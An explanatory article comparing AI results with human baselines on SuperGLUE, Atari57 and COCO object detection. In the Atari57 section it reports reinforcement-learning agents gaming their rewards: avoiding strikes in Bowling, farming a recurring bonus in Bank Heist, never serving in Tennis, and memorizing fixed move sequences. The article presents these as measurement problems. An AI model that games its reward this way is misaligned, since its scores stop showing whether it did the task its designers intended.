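A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, just above the human baseline of 89.8. The DeBERTa paper lists the score for each task, so anyone can recalculate the average. In the table below, the scores for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD are each the average of that task's two metrics.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, single model | Who leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
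| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | DeBERTa, 1.4 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.05 | People, 1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | People, 3.2 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | DeBERTa, 9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | DeBERTa, 2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | People, 0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 | People, 3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | People, 4.1 |
| Average | 89.79 | 89.88 | DeBERTa, 0.09 |

People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks, by a total of 12.6 points. DeBERTa scored higher on BoolQ and ReCoRD by a total of 4.2 points, so it had to win MultiRC by more than 8.4 points to have the higher average. It won by 9.1. Without MultiRC, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. DeBERTa's final lead of 0.09 points in the average is equivalent to one question in WSC.

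The ensemble beat people by a wider margin than the single model did on the full benchmark, but it scored higher than the single model only on CB, COPA and WiC. People still led on the same five tasks, and without MultiRC they would have beaten the ensemble too, 93.1 to 92.3.

Leaving out a task because people did badly on it is as arbitrary as leaving out one because they did well, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeBERTa didn't really pass. Without WSC, on which people did well, DeBERTa would have led the human average by 89.0 to 88.3. But the result depends heavily on one human score, and there are reasons to doubt that score in particular.

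In 2019, Raffel and colleagues noticed that T5 beat people by a wide margin on the reading tasks MultiRC and ReCoRD but trailed them on COPA and WSC. They suspected that the scoring of the two reading tasks favoured machine-produced answers. If SuperGLUE had scored MultiRC by F1 alone, people would have stayed ahead of the single model overall, by 91.7 to 91.4.

The answer key also has mistakes. Declerck and colleagues found a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, for which the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader would treat the two alike and so fail on exact match. A model may learn patterns in the training data that lead it to the expected answer, even though nothing justifies that answer. Declerck and colleagues found errors in other tasks too, but did not estimate how common such errors are, so it's hard to say how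 much higher the human score should have been. An extra 0.7 points on MultiRC would have put people level with the single model.

By the end of 2020, DeBERTa was probably about as good on average as the people SuperGLUE had measured, though with different strengths. The year before, the gap between models and people had been 18 points. But forecasters had to predict the exact date when a model would pass the human average, and that date depended partly on how a few annotators happened to do on one task.

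### The developers' caveat, and what came after

Pengcheng He and colleagues called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. Microsoft repeated the caveat when it announced the result. The researchers explained that people can use what they have learned from different tasks to do a new one with few or no examples, whereas DeBERTa needed fine-tuning for each task.

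Models without fine-tuning were far behind at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, which saw 32 solved examples per task, scored 71.8 in 2020, about the same as BERT++. In early 2023 ChatGPT, given no examples, got only 58% on COPA, where guessing gives 50%, according to tests that Declerck and colleagues cite. But Google's PaLM 2, released that May, scored 88.2 on MultiRC's F1 measure after seeing one example, the same as DeBERTa with fine-tuning, according to OpenCodePapers' *question answering on multirc*. The comparison is rough because the site seems to mix test-set and development-set results.

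The record among fine-tuned systems barely moved after DeBERTa. Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that he saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. Over the next 21 months the record rose by one point, to 91.3, which the Chinese company JD.com and its academic partners reached with Vega v2 in October 2022. By then the human baseline was eighth on the leaderboard.

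Vega v2 had 6 billion parameters and beat Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion and scored 90.4. Vega v2 also beat people on five of the eight tasks, and its average on the seven tasks other than MultiRC was 93.6, against 93.1 for people. Two other systems on the October 2022 leaderboard were practically level with people on those seven tasks. Without MultiRC, a model would still have passed the human baseline, but probably a year or more later than one did.

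Laboratories stopped reporting SuperGLUE results at different times. PaLM 2's developers still published results on at least one SuperGLUE task in May 2023, but nobody improved on the overall record that year. In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* dropped SuperGLUE from its yearly survey of AI performance and turned to newer tests of coding, advanced reasoning and agentic ability.

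## Atari57: how one learning agent passed the human score in all 57 games

On Atari57, average scores passed the human baseline years before any program beat it in every game. Rainbow, a DeepMind program from 2017, had a median score of about 200% on a scale where the human tester's score is 100%. But Rainbow and later programs still scored below the tester in a few games. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the tester in all 57, and most of its new features addressed those few games.

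### Learning from reward

The programs that play Atari57 use reinforcement learning: they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, which in an Atari game is the change in the score. The program, which researchers call an agent, receives the picture on the screen, chooses one of up to 18 combinations of joystick and button, and gets the next picture and any points it has won or lost. Over millions of steps it learns to prefer choices that lead to more points, without being given the rules or shown good moves.

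The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 2013, when researchers trained a neural network to choose joystick actions from the pixels on the screen, without features designed by people. DeepMind's version, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), estimates the total future reward for each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It then compares its estimate for that action with the points it received plus its estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the network to bring the two closer.

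Future points count for less than immediate ones. The program multiplies a reward by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, once for every step before the reward arrives. Programs that play Atari games usually make 15 decisions a second, so a reward one minute away is 900 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward keeps about 0.01% of its value, and the program practically ignores it. With a factor of 0.9999, the reward keeps 91%.

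### Where the games came from, and how they are scored

The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2012 to let programs play Atari 2600 games. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, one reason Bellemare's team gave for using these games was that independent companies had made them, so AI researchers could not design them to suit their own methods. The software supports more than 60 games, and researchers usually report results on the same 57. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used 56 because its software lacked Surround.

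Raw scores aren't comparable across games. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, while a good player of Chopper Command can score nearly a million. Researchers therefore convert each result to a human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (program − random play) / (human tester − random play) × 100%

In Skiing, for example, the player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and the score is negative because it depends on the time taken. Random play scored −17,098.1 and the tester scored −4,336.9, a difference of 12,761.2. Agent57 scored −4,202.6, which is 12,895.5 better than random play. Dividing 12,895.5 by 12,761.2 gives about 101%.

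Agent57's lead in Skiing was therefore only 134 points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs, with a reported spread of 608 points. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the average itself is uncertain by about 250 points, nearly twice the lead. The reported score was also the best average Agent57 reached at any time during training, which tends to overstate the performance of a program whose results go up and down. A later DeepMind paper, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), lists −4,289.5 for Agent57 in Skiing, a human-normalized score of 100.4%. Agent57 met the threshold, but on these numbers it was about level with the human tester in Skiing.

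In other games its lead was enormous:

| Game | Random play | Tester | Agent57 | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −4,202.6 | 101% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 117% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 23.9 | 1,933% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 790.4 | 2,739% |
| James Bond | 29.0 | 302.8 | 135,785 | 49,582% |

These percentages depend as much on the tester and the game as on Agent57. A perfect game of Pong would score 118%, and the best possible run in Skiing, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues put at −3,272, would score 108%. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the tester scored only 2.2 points more than random play, so each point adds 45 percentage points.

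### The games that programs could not learn

According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, all earlier programs of this kind had consistently failed in four games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing.

The difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall is exploration. A player may need to take hundreds of correct actions before scoring any points. A program that tries random actions will almost never get that far, and it has nothing to learn from until it scores.

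In Skiing and Solaris, the program gets plenty of experience but can't easily tell which of its actions mattered. Skiing adds five seconds for each missed gate, but gives the whole score only at the end of the run. A program that misses the second gate gets no sign of the mistake until it has made hundreds of other decisions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A fix for one kind of game could make a program worse at others. Never Give Up, DeepMind's previous program, explored well enough to become the first to score in Pitfall without special knowledge of the game. But it did badly in some games that older programs had mastered. In Surround, where each player tries to trap the other, Never Give Up did about as well as random play, while R2D2, its predecessor, got the best possible score. Each of the two programs beat the human tester in just over 50 games, but they failed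 in different ones.

### How Agent57 worked

Agent57 started from Never Give Up and kept its main idea, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The program can learn from this reward before it has scored any points.

The extra reward has two parts. The first measures novelty within the current round of play. The program stores the situations it has encountered since the round began, and the reward is high when the current situation is unlike them. It compares only features that its own actions can affect. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that otherwise a program in a busy city could keep earning the reward just by standing still and watching the traffic.

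The second part measures novelty over the whole of training. The program contains a network with random, fixed settings, and a second network that learns to predict the first one's output. The predictions are good for screens that the program has seen often and bad for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error shows how new a screen is. Write e for the novelty within a round and α for this long-run measure. The novelty reward is then

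e × min(max(α, 1), 5).

The long-run measure can therefore multiply the reward by up to five but never reduce it below e.

The program then has to balance novelty against points. Agent57 learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, at once. Policy j tries to maximize

game reward + βⱼ × novelty reward,

where βⱼ runs from 0 for a policy that cares only about points to 0.3 for the most exploratory one. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. The exploratory policies have short time horizons because novelty rewards arrive all the time, and the policies that aim for points have long ones because points may be rare.

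Never Give Up had a similar family of policies, but a single network estimated the future value of both kinds of reward together. Agent57 uses two networks with the same design, one for points and one for novelty, and adds their estimates:

Q = Q(points) + βⱼ × Q(novelty).

The researchers tested this change in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Picking up the coin earned one point and ended the round. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty visits every other square and avoids the coin. As the researchers increased the weight on novelty, the policy for points got worse with one network but kept finding the coin with two. Surround has the same structure, since trapping the opponent earns a point and returns the game to its starting position. The second network raised the score in Surround from about chance to nearly perfect.

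Agent57 also decides which policies to use. Never Give Up had played equally often with each of them, however little some contributed. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, which is a method for choosing among options when only experience shows how well each one pays. At the start of a round it picks the policy with the highest value of

average game score in recent rounds + 1/√(number of recent rounds with that policy).

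The second term favours policies that the agent hasn't tried much lately. Only the last 160 rounds count, because a policy that was useless early in training may be the best one later. Half the time, Agent57 picks a policy at random instead of using the formula. It runs 256 copies of the game at once, each with its own bandit.

In Skiing, the bandit quickly settled on a long horizon. In several other games, such as Gravitar and Crazy Climber, it began with exploratory policies and later switched to policies for scoring points. When the researchers gave R2D2 a long horizon in every game, with a discount factor of 0.9999, training became very unstable and the overall results got worse, so choosing a horizon for each game was useful.

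Finally, the researchers trained the network on longer stretches of play, 160 steps instead of 80, or roughly 11 seconds instead of 5. This slowed learning at first but improved the final scores, most of all in Solaris. Agent57 scored about 44,200 there with the longer stretches and 17,300 with the shorter ones. Both scores are above the tester's 12,327, so Agent57 would have passed either way.

The researchers tested the agent on ten difficult games, leaving out one change at a time, and found that every change helped. Going back to a single network lowered the score by more than 20%, and adding the bandit to the older R2D2 raised its score by nearly as much.

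### From 78 billion frames to 390 million

Researchers measure an agent's practice in frames, the individual pictures that the console draws 60 times a second. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours. Agent57 passed the tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play in each game. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer. Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

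Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind presented MEME, a revised Agent57 that passed the tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. The headline figure of 200 times faster compares how long each agent took to pass the tester in its slowest game. For individual games, the speed-up ranged from 9 times in Road Runner to 721 times in Skiing, with a median of 35.

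MEME learned more from each round of play than Agent57 did. It trained all of its policies on every round, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it. MEME also trained on stored play more often.

The change that made the most difference in the researchers' tests was to the estimates that the network learns from. DQN and its successors adjust their estimates for each screen partly to match their own estimates for the next one. To keep this feedback from making learning unstable, Agent57 took the next screen's estimates from an older copy of the network, which it replaced only every 1,500 updates. As a result, a rare success was slow to change the estimates for earlier screens. MEME takes the next screen's estimates from the current network and uses the older copy as a check. It skips an update if an estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further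 away.

On Skiing, MEME scored −3,273.4 after a billion frames, almost exactly the best possible score, with a spread of less than five points. Agent57 scored worse than random play after the same number of frames.

But MEME's median score after a billion frames was 1,185%, lower than the fully trained Agent57's 1,933%. The researchers had also tuned MEME's settings on eight of the 57 games, including Skiing, Pitfall, Solaris and Montezuma's Revenge. This is normal practice on Atari57, which has no separate test games, but it means the researchers already knew the hardest games when they designed the program.

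Agent57 and MEME each use one learning method and one set of settings for all 57 games, but the researchers trained a new network from scratch on each game alone. SuperGLUE teams similarly fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest training one network to play all 57 games as future work.

### Who held the record depends on the average

Anyone who asked for the Atari57 record in the spring of 2020 could have got several correct answers. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead with a model of the game that it has learned, had higher average scores than Agent57. So did a version of R2D2 to which the Agent57 team had added a bandit. These are the figures that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published:

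| Measure | Agent57 | R2D2 with bandit | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the tester | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |

Kapturowski and colleagues give MuZero a lower mean of 4,998% and a lower median of 2,041%, but it still leads Agent57 on both.

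The mean depends heavily on a few games with very high percentages. James Bond alone accounts for 870 of the 4,766 points in Agent57's mean. MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which no failure in another game could offset. The median is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it would be the same whether a program failed completely in its 28 worst games or came close to the median in all of them.

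DeepMind's announcement of Agent57 uses 20 imaginary tasks to show how a high average can hide failure on some tasks. One program scores 500% on eight of them, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, which gives a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. Another scores 150% on every task. The first has the higher mean and median, though it can't do eight of the tasks at all.

MuZero was rather like the first program. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, almost nothing in Venture, and less than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Its 51 wins include Tennis, where it scored 0 and the tester scored −8.3. MuZero may have won there by never serving. Toromanoff and colleagues had noticed that programs often learn not to serve in Tennis, because they lose far more points than they win while exploring.

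The capped mean avoids these problems by giving no credit for anything above the tester's score. It reaches 100% only when a program at least matches the tester in every game, so it is a good measure of whether a program can learn every game in the set. But it can't distinguish between two programs that have both reached 100%, such as Agent57 and MEME. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, recommends reporting the mean and the median together, since they serve different purposes.

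A forecasting question about Atari57 therefore has to name the measure. A question about the highest median score would have resolved in favour of MuZero, while one about the first program to beat the human tester in all 57 games would have resolved in favour of Agent57. Progress on the first measure was also a poor guide to progress on the second. Average scores rose for eight years, but according to DeepMind's announcement, programs published in 2019 still did poorly in the same games as those from 2012.

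### Was the human baseline too low?

Toromanoff and colleagues consider it misleading to call a program superhuman for beating the tester, and propose comparing programs with the human world record instead. On the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median world record is 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

Toromanoff and colleagues scored programs on a new scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. The best program they tested, which combined Rainbow with another method, had a median score of 3.1%, meaning that it scored about 3% or less in half of the games.

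Some of the causes were odd. Rainbow's designers capped every reward at one point to make training more stable. In Bowling this made a perfect game worth no more than a single pin, so the program learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist a bonus reappeared whenever the program changed level, and once it had learned this, it spent the rest of its time collecting that bonus. In River Raid a person would guess that the fuel containers should be picked up, but the program shot them for points and soon ran out of fuel.

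Agent57 did much better than these programs, but mostly in the same uneven way. Fan gives it a mean of 126% on the world-record scale, but a few huge scores had again pulled up the mean. When Fan compared the leading programs of 2021, including Agent57 and MuZero, at least 35 of the 57 human world records still stood.

Fan also objects to the amount of practice. Agent57's full training took about 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play, and no human record holder could have practiced that long because the console isn't that old. Fan would call a program superhuman only if it also learned about as quickly as people do, and suggests a limit of 200 million frames, or 38 days of play.

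Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use the tester's score only as a mark of reasonable play, and a low baseline suits that purpose. A score of 3% of the world record could reflect decent or hopeless play, depending on the game, but a program that can't match the tester's two hours of practice after years of its own has clearly failed to learn something. The tester's score was useful for identifying such failures, but it is much less informative in James Bond, where a program can score hundreds of times as high as the tester.

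The human baseline also varies between papers. Agent57's paper gives the human score in the game Alien as 7,127.7, while a table in *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) gives 6,371.3. A program that does well in Alien would score about 12% higher relative to the human baseline if the second figure were used, with no change in how it plays. In Montezuma's Revenge the two human scores are 4,753.3 and 4,182, so a program that scored 4,500 would beat only the lower one.

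### Rules that change the scores

An Atari 2600 game in this software has no randomness. If a program presses the same buttons at the same moments, the same things happen, so it can in principle get a high score by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. To prevent this, Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions" in 2018. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the software repeats the program's previous action instead of taking its new one. A memorized sequence soon goes wrong, but a program that reacts to the screen can recover.

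Agent57's main results come from games without sticky actions. The researchers varied only the start of each game, by making the program wait a random number of steps, up to 30, so it is unclear how much Agent57 relied on the games being predictable. MEME's results are somewhat reassuring. Kapturowski and colleagues trained and tested it with and without sticky actions, and with them it still passed the human tester in all 57 games, though it needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million and its mean score fell from 4,087% to 3,463%.

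In many Atari games the player has several lives. Some researchers ended a training round when the program lost its first life, which teaches it to avoid dying but uses knowledge about the game that a general method shouldn't need. Machado and colleagues recommend ending the round only when the game is over. They also recommend offering the program all 18 actions in every game, because removing the useless ones gives it information about the game. Agent57 followed both recommendations.

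The time limit can matter even more. In Atlantis and Enduro a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it may play. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit, and that researchers have used both. They believe one published Atlantis score was too high to reach in the 30 minutes allowed. Agent57 could play for 30 minutes, whereas DeepMind's original tests stopped the human tester after five. If the human scores that Agent57 had to beat came from five-minute rounds, the program had a large advantage in games like these.

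Toromanoff and colleagues would remove the 30-minute limit, since people set their records over many hours, and would cut a round off only after five minutes without any reward. Fan prefers to keep the limit because a program playing Kangaroo can repeat the same loop forever.

The software also has faults. Battle Zone can freeze so that no action has any effect, and in Asterix the score resets to zero when it reaches a million. A program that plays Asterix almost perfectly can therefore score lower than a weaker one.

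Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the stricter rules by retraining Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lost lives. Its median score on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. They found this drop was about as large as the difference between Rainbow and DQN under the same rules, and Rainbow combined several years of improvements to DQN. A higher score in a newer paper may therefore not show progress if the two papers used different rules.

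### What Atari research has measured since

Once two programs had beaten the human tester in all 57 games, that threshold could no longer measure progress. Researchers kept using the games, but with other goals.

One goal was to beat the human world records. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that broke 24 of them within a billion frames, leaving 33 unbroken. Agent57 had picked one of its policies for each round, while the new program mixes several policies and learns which mixture to use. Its mean score was 10,078% of the human tester's, more than twice Agent57's. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the new program's average on the world-record scale as 76.67%, with a cap on how much any one game can add.

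Researchers also wanted agents to learn from less play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours, which is close to the human tester's practice time. Its 26 games leave out all four that programs had failed at before Agent57. Kapturowski and colleagues see this as a weakness, because it gives researchers little reason to work on games that require long exploration. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still used the tester's scores on the 26 games as its reference, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) took its human scores for the same kind of comparison from the Agent57 paper.

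DeepMind also used Atari to automate the design of learning methods. People designed the rules that DQN, Agent57 and MEME use to adjust their networks. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for such a rule. According to *Paper Notes*, a 2026 summary of the study, the resulting rule, Disco57, did better on Atari than earlier rules designed by people. Its average over the middle half of the scores was 13.86 times the tester's level. The rule also worked on other game benchmarks not used in the search, which is better evidence of generality than another high score on Atari.

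General-purpose programs still do badly at many of the games. JAT is a single model trained on many kinds of task, so it comes closer than Agent57 to being one player of all 57 games. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that JAT scored 772% in Boxing but 17% in Alien, 1% in Asteroids and about 0% in Bowling. A method for adjusting the model while it plays raised its score in Alien to 26% but left Asteroids at 1%.

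*AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, on 20 Atari games, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models. For 16 of the games, the researchers could compare them with older-style programs, each trained on a single game by reinforcement learning. The specialized programs came first in 14 of those games.

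## MS COCO: how object-detection records rose from 2020 to 2023

The object-detection record on COCO rose from 57.3 AP in December 2020 to 66.0 in 2023. The rise is hard to interpret without a human baseline, especially because the later systems trained on many more images than the earlier ones.

### The photographs and their labels

Lin and colleagues wanted photographs in which objects are partly hidden, off to one side or surrounded by clutter, because they thought existing systems did well mainly on neat pictures of a single object. A Flickr search for "dog" tends to return pictures of large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned messier pictures that often contained several other kinds of object. The average COCO picture has 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, an earlier detection benchmark.

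The researchers combined lists of object types from earlier work with the things that several children aged 4 to 8 named around them, and then voted. They chose 91 types with everyday names, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd", and left out things without clear edges, such as sky and grass. The detection task uses 80 of the 91 types.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then labelled the pictures in three steps. Eight people marked which object types each picture contained, and a type counted as present if any of them had marked it. Eight people then put a cross on each object of that type, up to ten per person. Finally, one worker traced each object's outline, and three to five others judged whether the outline fitted. Only about a third of the workers passed the training task for tracing.

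COCO also has labels for other tasks. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists five written captions per picture, the body positions of 250,000 people, and 91 kinds of background. Forecasters probably preferred box AP because more systems report it. When Microsoft researchers compared their detector with six earlier ones in 2021, all six had a score for boxes, but only four had one for outlines. Captions are also harder to score, since many sentences can correctly describe the same picture.

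Since 2017, researchers have mostly used 118,000 of the pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and about 20,000 for a test set called test-dev. A server scores test-dev results, as one does for SuperGLUE. For the detectors below, validation and test-dev scores differ by less than a point.

### How average precision works

A detector gives each object it finds a box, a type and a confidence. COCO's scoring program compares the box with the labelled one by their intersection over union (IoU):

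IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose the labelled box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 9,000 = 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. COCO uses ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and this box counts as correct at the seven up to 0.80. If it were also 10 pixels too low, the IoU would be 0.68, and it would count as correct at only four. For an object 20 pixels wide, a sideways error of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.33, which fails at every threshold.

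The next step is to combine these judgments into a score for each type of object. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, complain that online explanations of AP contradict one another, and set out the procedure. For dogs, say, the program ranks all the detector's dog boxes, across all the pictures, by confidence. It goes down the list and counts a box as correct if its IoU with a labelled dog reaches the threshold and no earlier box has already claimed that dog. At each point in the list it calculates two numbers:

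precision = correct boxes so far / all boxes so far

recall = labelled dogs found so far / all labelled dogs

AP is, roughly, the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has two dogs and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the AP is about 83 out of 100. If the wrong box had come last, the AP would have been 100. Mistakes therefore lower a detector's AP very little if it gives them low confidence.

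The COCO score, AP, is the average of 800 numbers, one for each pairing of 80 object types with ten thresholds. An AP of 60 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 60% of the objects.

### How the detectors improved

A detector has a backbone, which turns the picture into features, and a head, which uses those features to predict boxes around objects. Researchers raised the record by changing the backbone, the head, the training pictures or all three.

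Google's Copy-Paste method makes new training pictures out of old ones. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) took two pictures at random, resized each to between a tenth and twice its original size, and pasted some of the objects from one onto the other. They didn't try to make the result realistic, so a giraffe could end up beside a soccer player at a very different scale. They also used self-training, in which a trained model labels new pictures and a second model learns from those labels. Their detector scored 57.3, but they note that entries in COCO's 2019 competition had done better, so the starting record for this period depends on which results are counted.

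Their backbone was convolutional: it combined neighbouring pixels with small filters. *Swin Transformer* (2021) replaced this with a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and T5. Comparing every part of a large picture with every other part would be slow, so Swin compares parts only within small windows. The next layer shifts the windows by half their width so that information can pass between them. Without this shift, a small version's AP dropped from 50.5 to 47.7. The largest version scored 58.7.

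*Dynamic Head* (2021) combined the Swin backbone with a new head that weights features according to the object's size, its position and the task (naming the object or placing the box). With extra images from the ImageNet benchmark, it scored 60.6.

*Swin Transformer V2* (2021) then increased the backbone from 197 million parameters to 3 billion. The original design could not complete training even at 658 million, because the values in its deeper layers grew too large. The new version limits this growth by rescaling each block's output before adding it to the rest of the network. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 on COCO.

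In March 2022, *DINO* (2022) took the record with a detector less than a tenth of that size. DINO is a set-prediction detector, which has a fixed number of slots that each produce one box or nothing. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, and the detector is penalized if another slot produces a box for the same object. It therefore learns not to produce duplicates, whereas older detectors usually proposed several overlapping boxes for one object and relied on a hand-written rule to remove the extras.

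The original detector of this kind, DETR, needed 500 passes through the training images to reach an AP of 43.3, while DINO reached 49.0 in 12 passes with a similar backbone. One of DINO's improvements was to train the detector to correct boxes containing deliberate errors. With a larger backbone and more training images, DINO scored 63.3.

*InternImage* (2022) combined DINO's detector with a very large convolutional backbone, whose filters can adjust where they sample the image. Its score of 65.4 showed that a record-setting backbone did not have to be a transformer.

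In set prediction, each object trains only one slot, so the network gets little feedback from each picture. Zong, Song and Liu (2022) tried to fix this in *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training*. Their method, Co-DETR, adds temporary heads that work like older detectors and learn from several boxes per object. The researchers remove these heads after training, so the finished detector is no slower. Co-DETR reached 66.0 on COCO using EVA-02, a backbone from March 2023, so this result came after the paper's first version, which appeared in November 2022.

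### How much came from more pictures

The systems differ greatly in size and in the pictures they learned from:

| System | Date | AP on test-dev | Parameters | Main extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-Paste | Dec 2020 | 57.3 | 185 million | About 700,000 without human labels |
| Swin | Mar 2021 | 58.7 | 284 million | 14 million from ImageNet |
| Dynamic Head | Jun 2021 | 60.6 | Over 200 million | ImageNet, with boxes from a model |
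| Swin V2 | Nov 2021 | 63.1 | 3 billion | 70 million, then Objects365 |
| DINO | Mar 2022 | 63.3 | 218 million | 14 million from ImageNet, then Objects365 |
| InternImage | Nov 2022 | 65.4 | 2.18 billion | 427 million, then Objects365 |
| Co-DETR | 2023 | 66.0 | 304 million in the backbone | EVA-02's pretraining, then Objects365 |

Other systems held the record in between, such as Soft Teacher with 61.3 and Florence with 62.4, both in 2021. Metaculus used DINO's 63.3 as the record for 14 January 2022, but DINO's paper came out in March. By publication date, the record that January was Swin V2's 63.1.

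Objects365 is a collection of 1.7 million pictures with labelled boxes, about 14 times as many as COCO's training set. All four of the last systems trained on it before they trained on COCO. Several of the papers tested a system with and without a particular change, which helps to separate the causes. In each row below, both scores come from the same set of COCO pictures:

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
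|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting objects into training pictures | 54.8 | 56.0 | 1.2 |
| Adding self-training on about 700,000 pictures | 56.0 | 57.3 | 1.3 |
| Swin in place of a convolutional backbone of similar size | 48.3 | 51.9 | 3.6 |
| Adding ImageNet pictures to Dynamic Head's training | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
| Making Swin V2 about 15 times larger, with more pictures | 60.8 | 63.1 | 2.3 |
| Adding Objects365 to DINO's training | 58.5 | 63.1 | 4.6 |
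| Making InternImage 3.6 times larger, with more pictures | 64.3 | 65.4 | 1.1 |
| Adding Co-DETR's temporary heads to DINO | 58.5 | 59.5 | 1.0 |

The largest gain, more than half the rise in the record from 2020 to 2023, came from adding the Objects365 pictures. Its size is approximate because DINO's score without those pictures comes from Zong and colleagues' paper, and other settings may have differed. Dynamic Head equalled Swin's 58.7 without the ImageNet pictures and beat it once its developers added them, so its new record came from the extra data, although the new head also needed less training time and no object outlines.

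The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because the larger Swin V2 was also the only version trained on Objects365. "Swin Transformer V2" says that its comparisons did not try to match training data. DINO did slightly better with the same kind of extra data and far fewer parameters, which suggests that much of Swin V2's gain came from the extra training images. Co-DETR likewise beat InternImage with a much smaller network.

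Comparing detectors trained with and without extra pictures in the detection stage gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Without extra pictures, the best validation score rose 4.8 points, from 55.9 in the Copy-Paste paper to 60.7 in Zong and colleagues' paper. With extra pictures, the scores were 57.0 and 65.9, a rise of 8.9. So better methods and backbones could account for about half of the progress, and extra data and larger models for the rest. The part due to method alone may be smaller, because even the detector that scored 60.7 used a backbone trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures.

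Some of the apparent progress came from how researchers tested their systems. Many run a detector on several resized or flipped copies of each picture and combine the results. Swin scored 58.7 this way and 57.7 without it. Copy-Paste scored 57.3 without it, so Swin's lead under the same conditions was 0.4 points instead of 1.4.

### How high could a score go?

Borji and Iranmanesh estimated a ceiling on AP in 2019 by assuming that a detector could place every box perfectly. They had a good image classifier name the object in each labelled box and used its confidence to rank the boxes. This gave an AP of 78.2 on the validation set, while the best detector they compared scored 46.9. By 2023 Co-DETR had reached 65.9, about 60% of the way from 46.9 to the ceiling.

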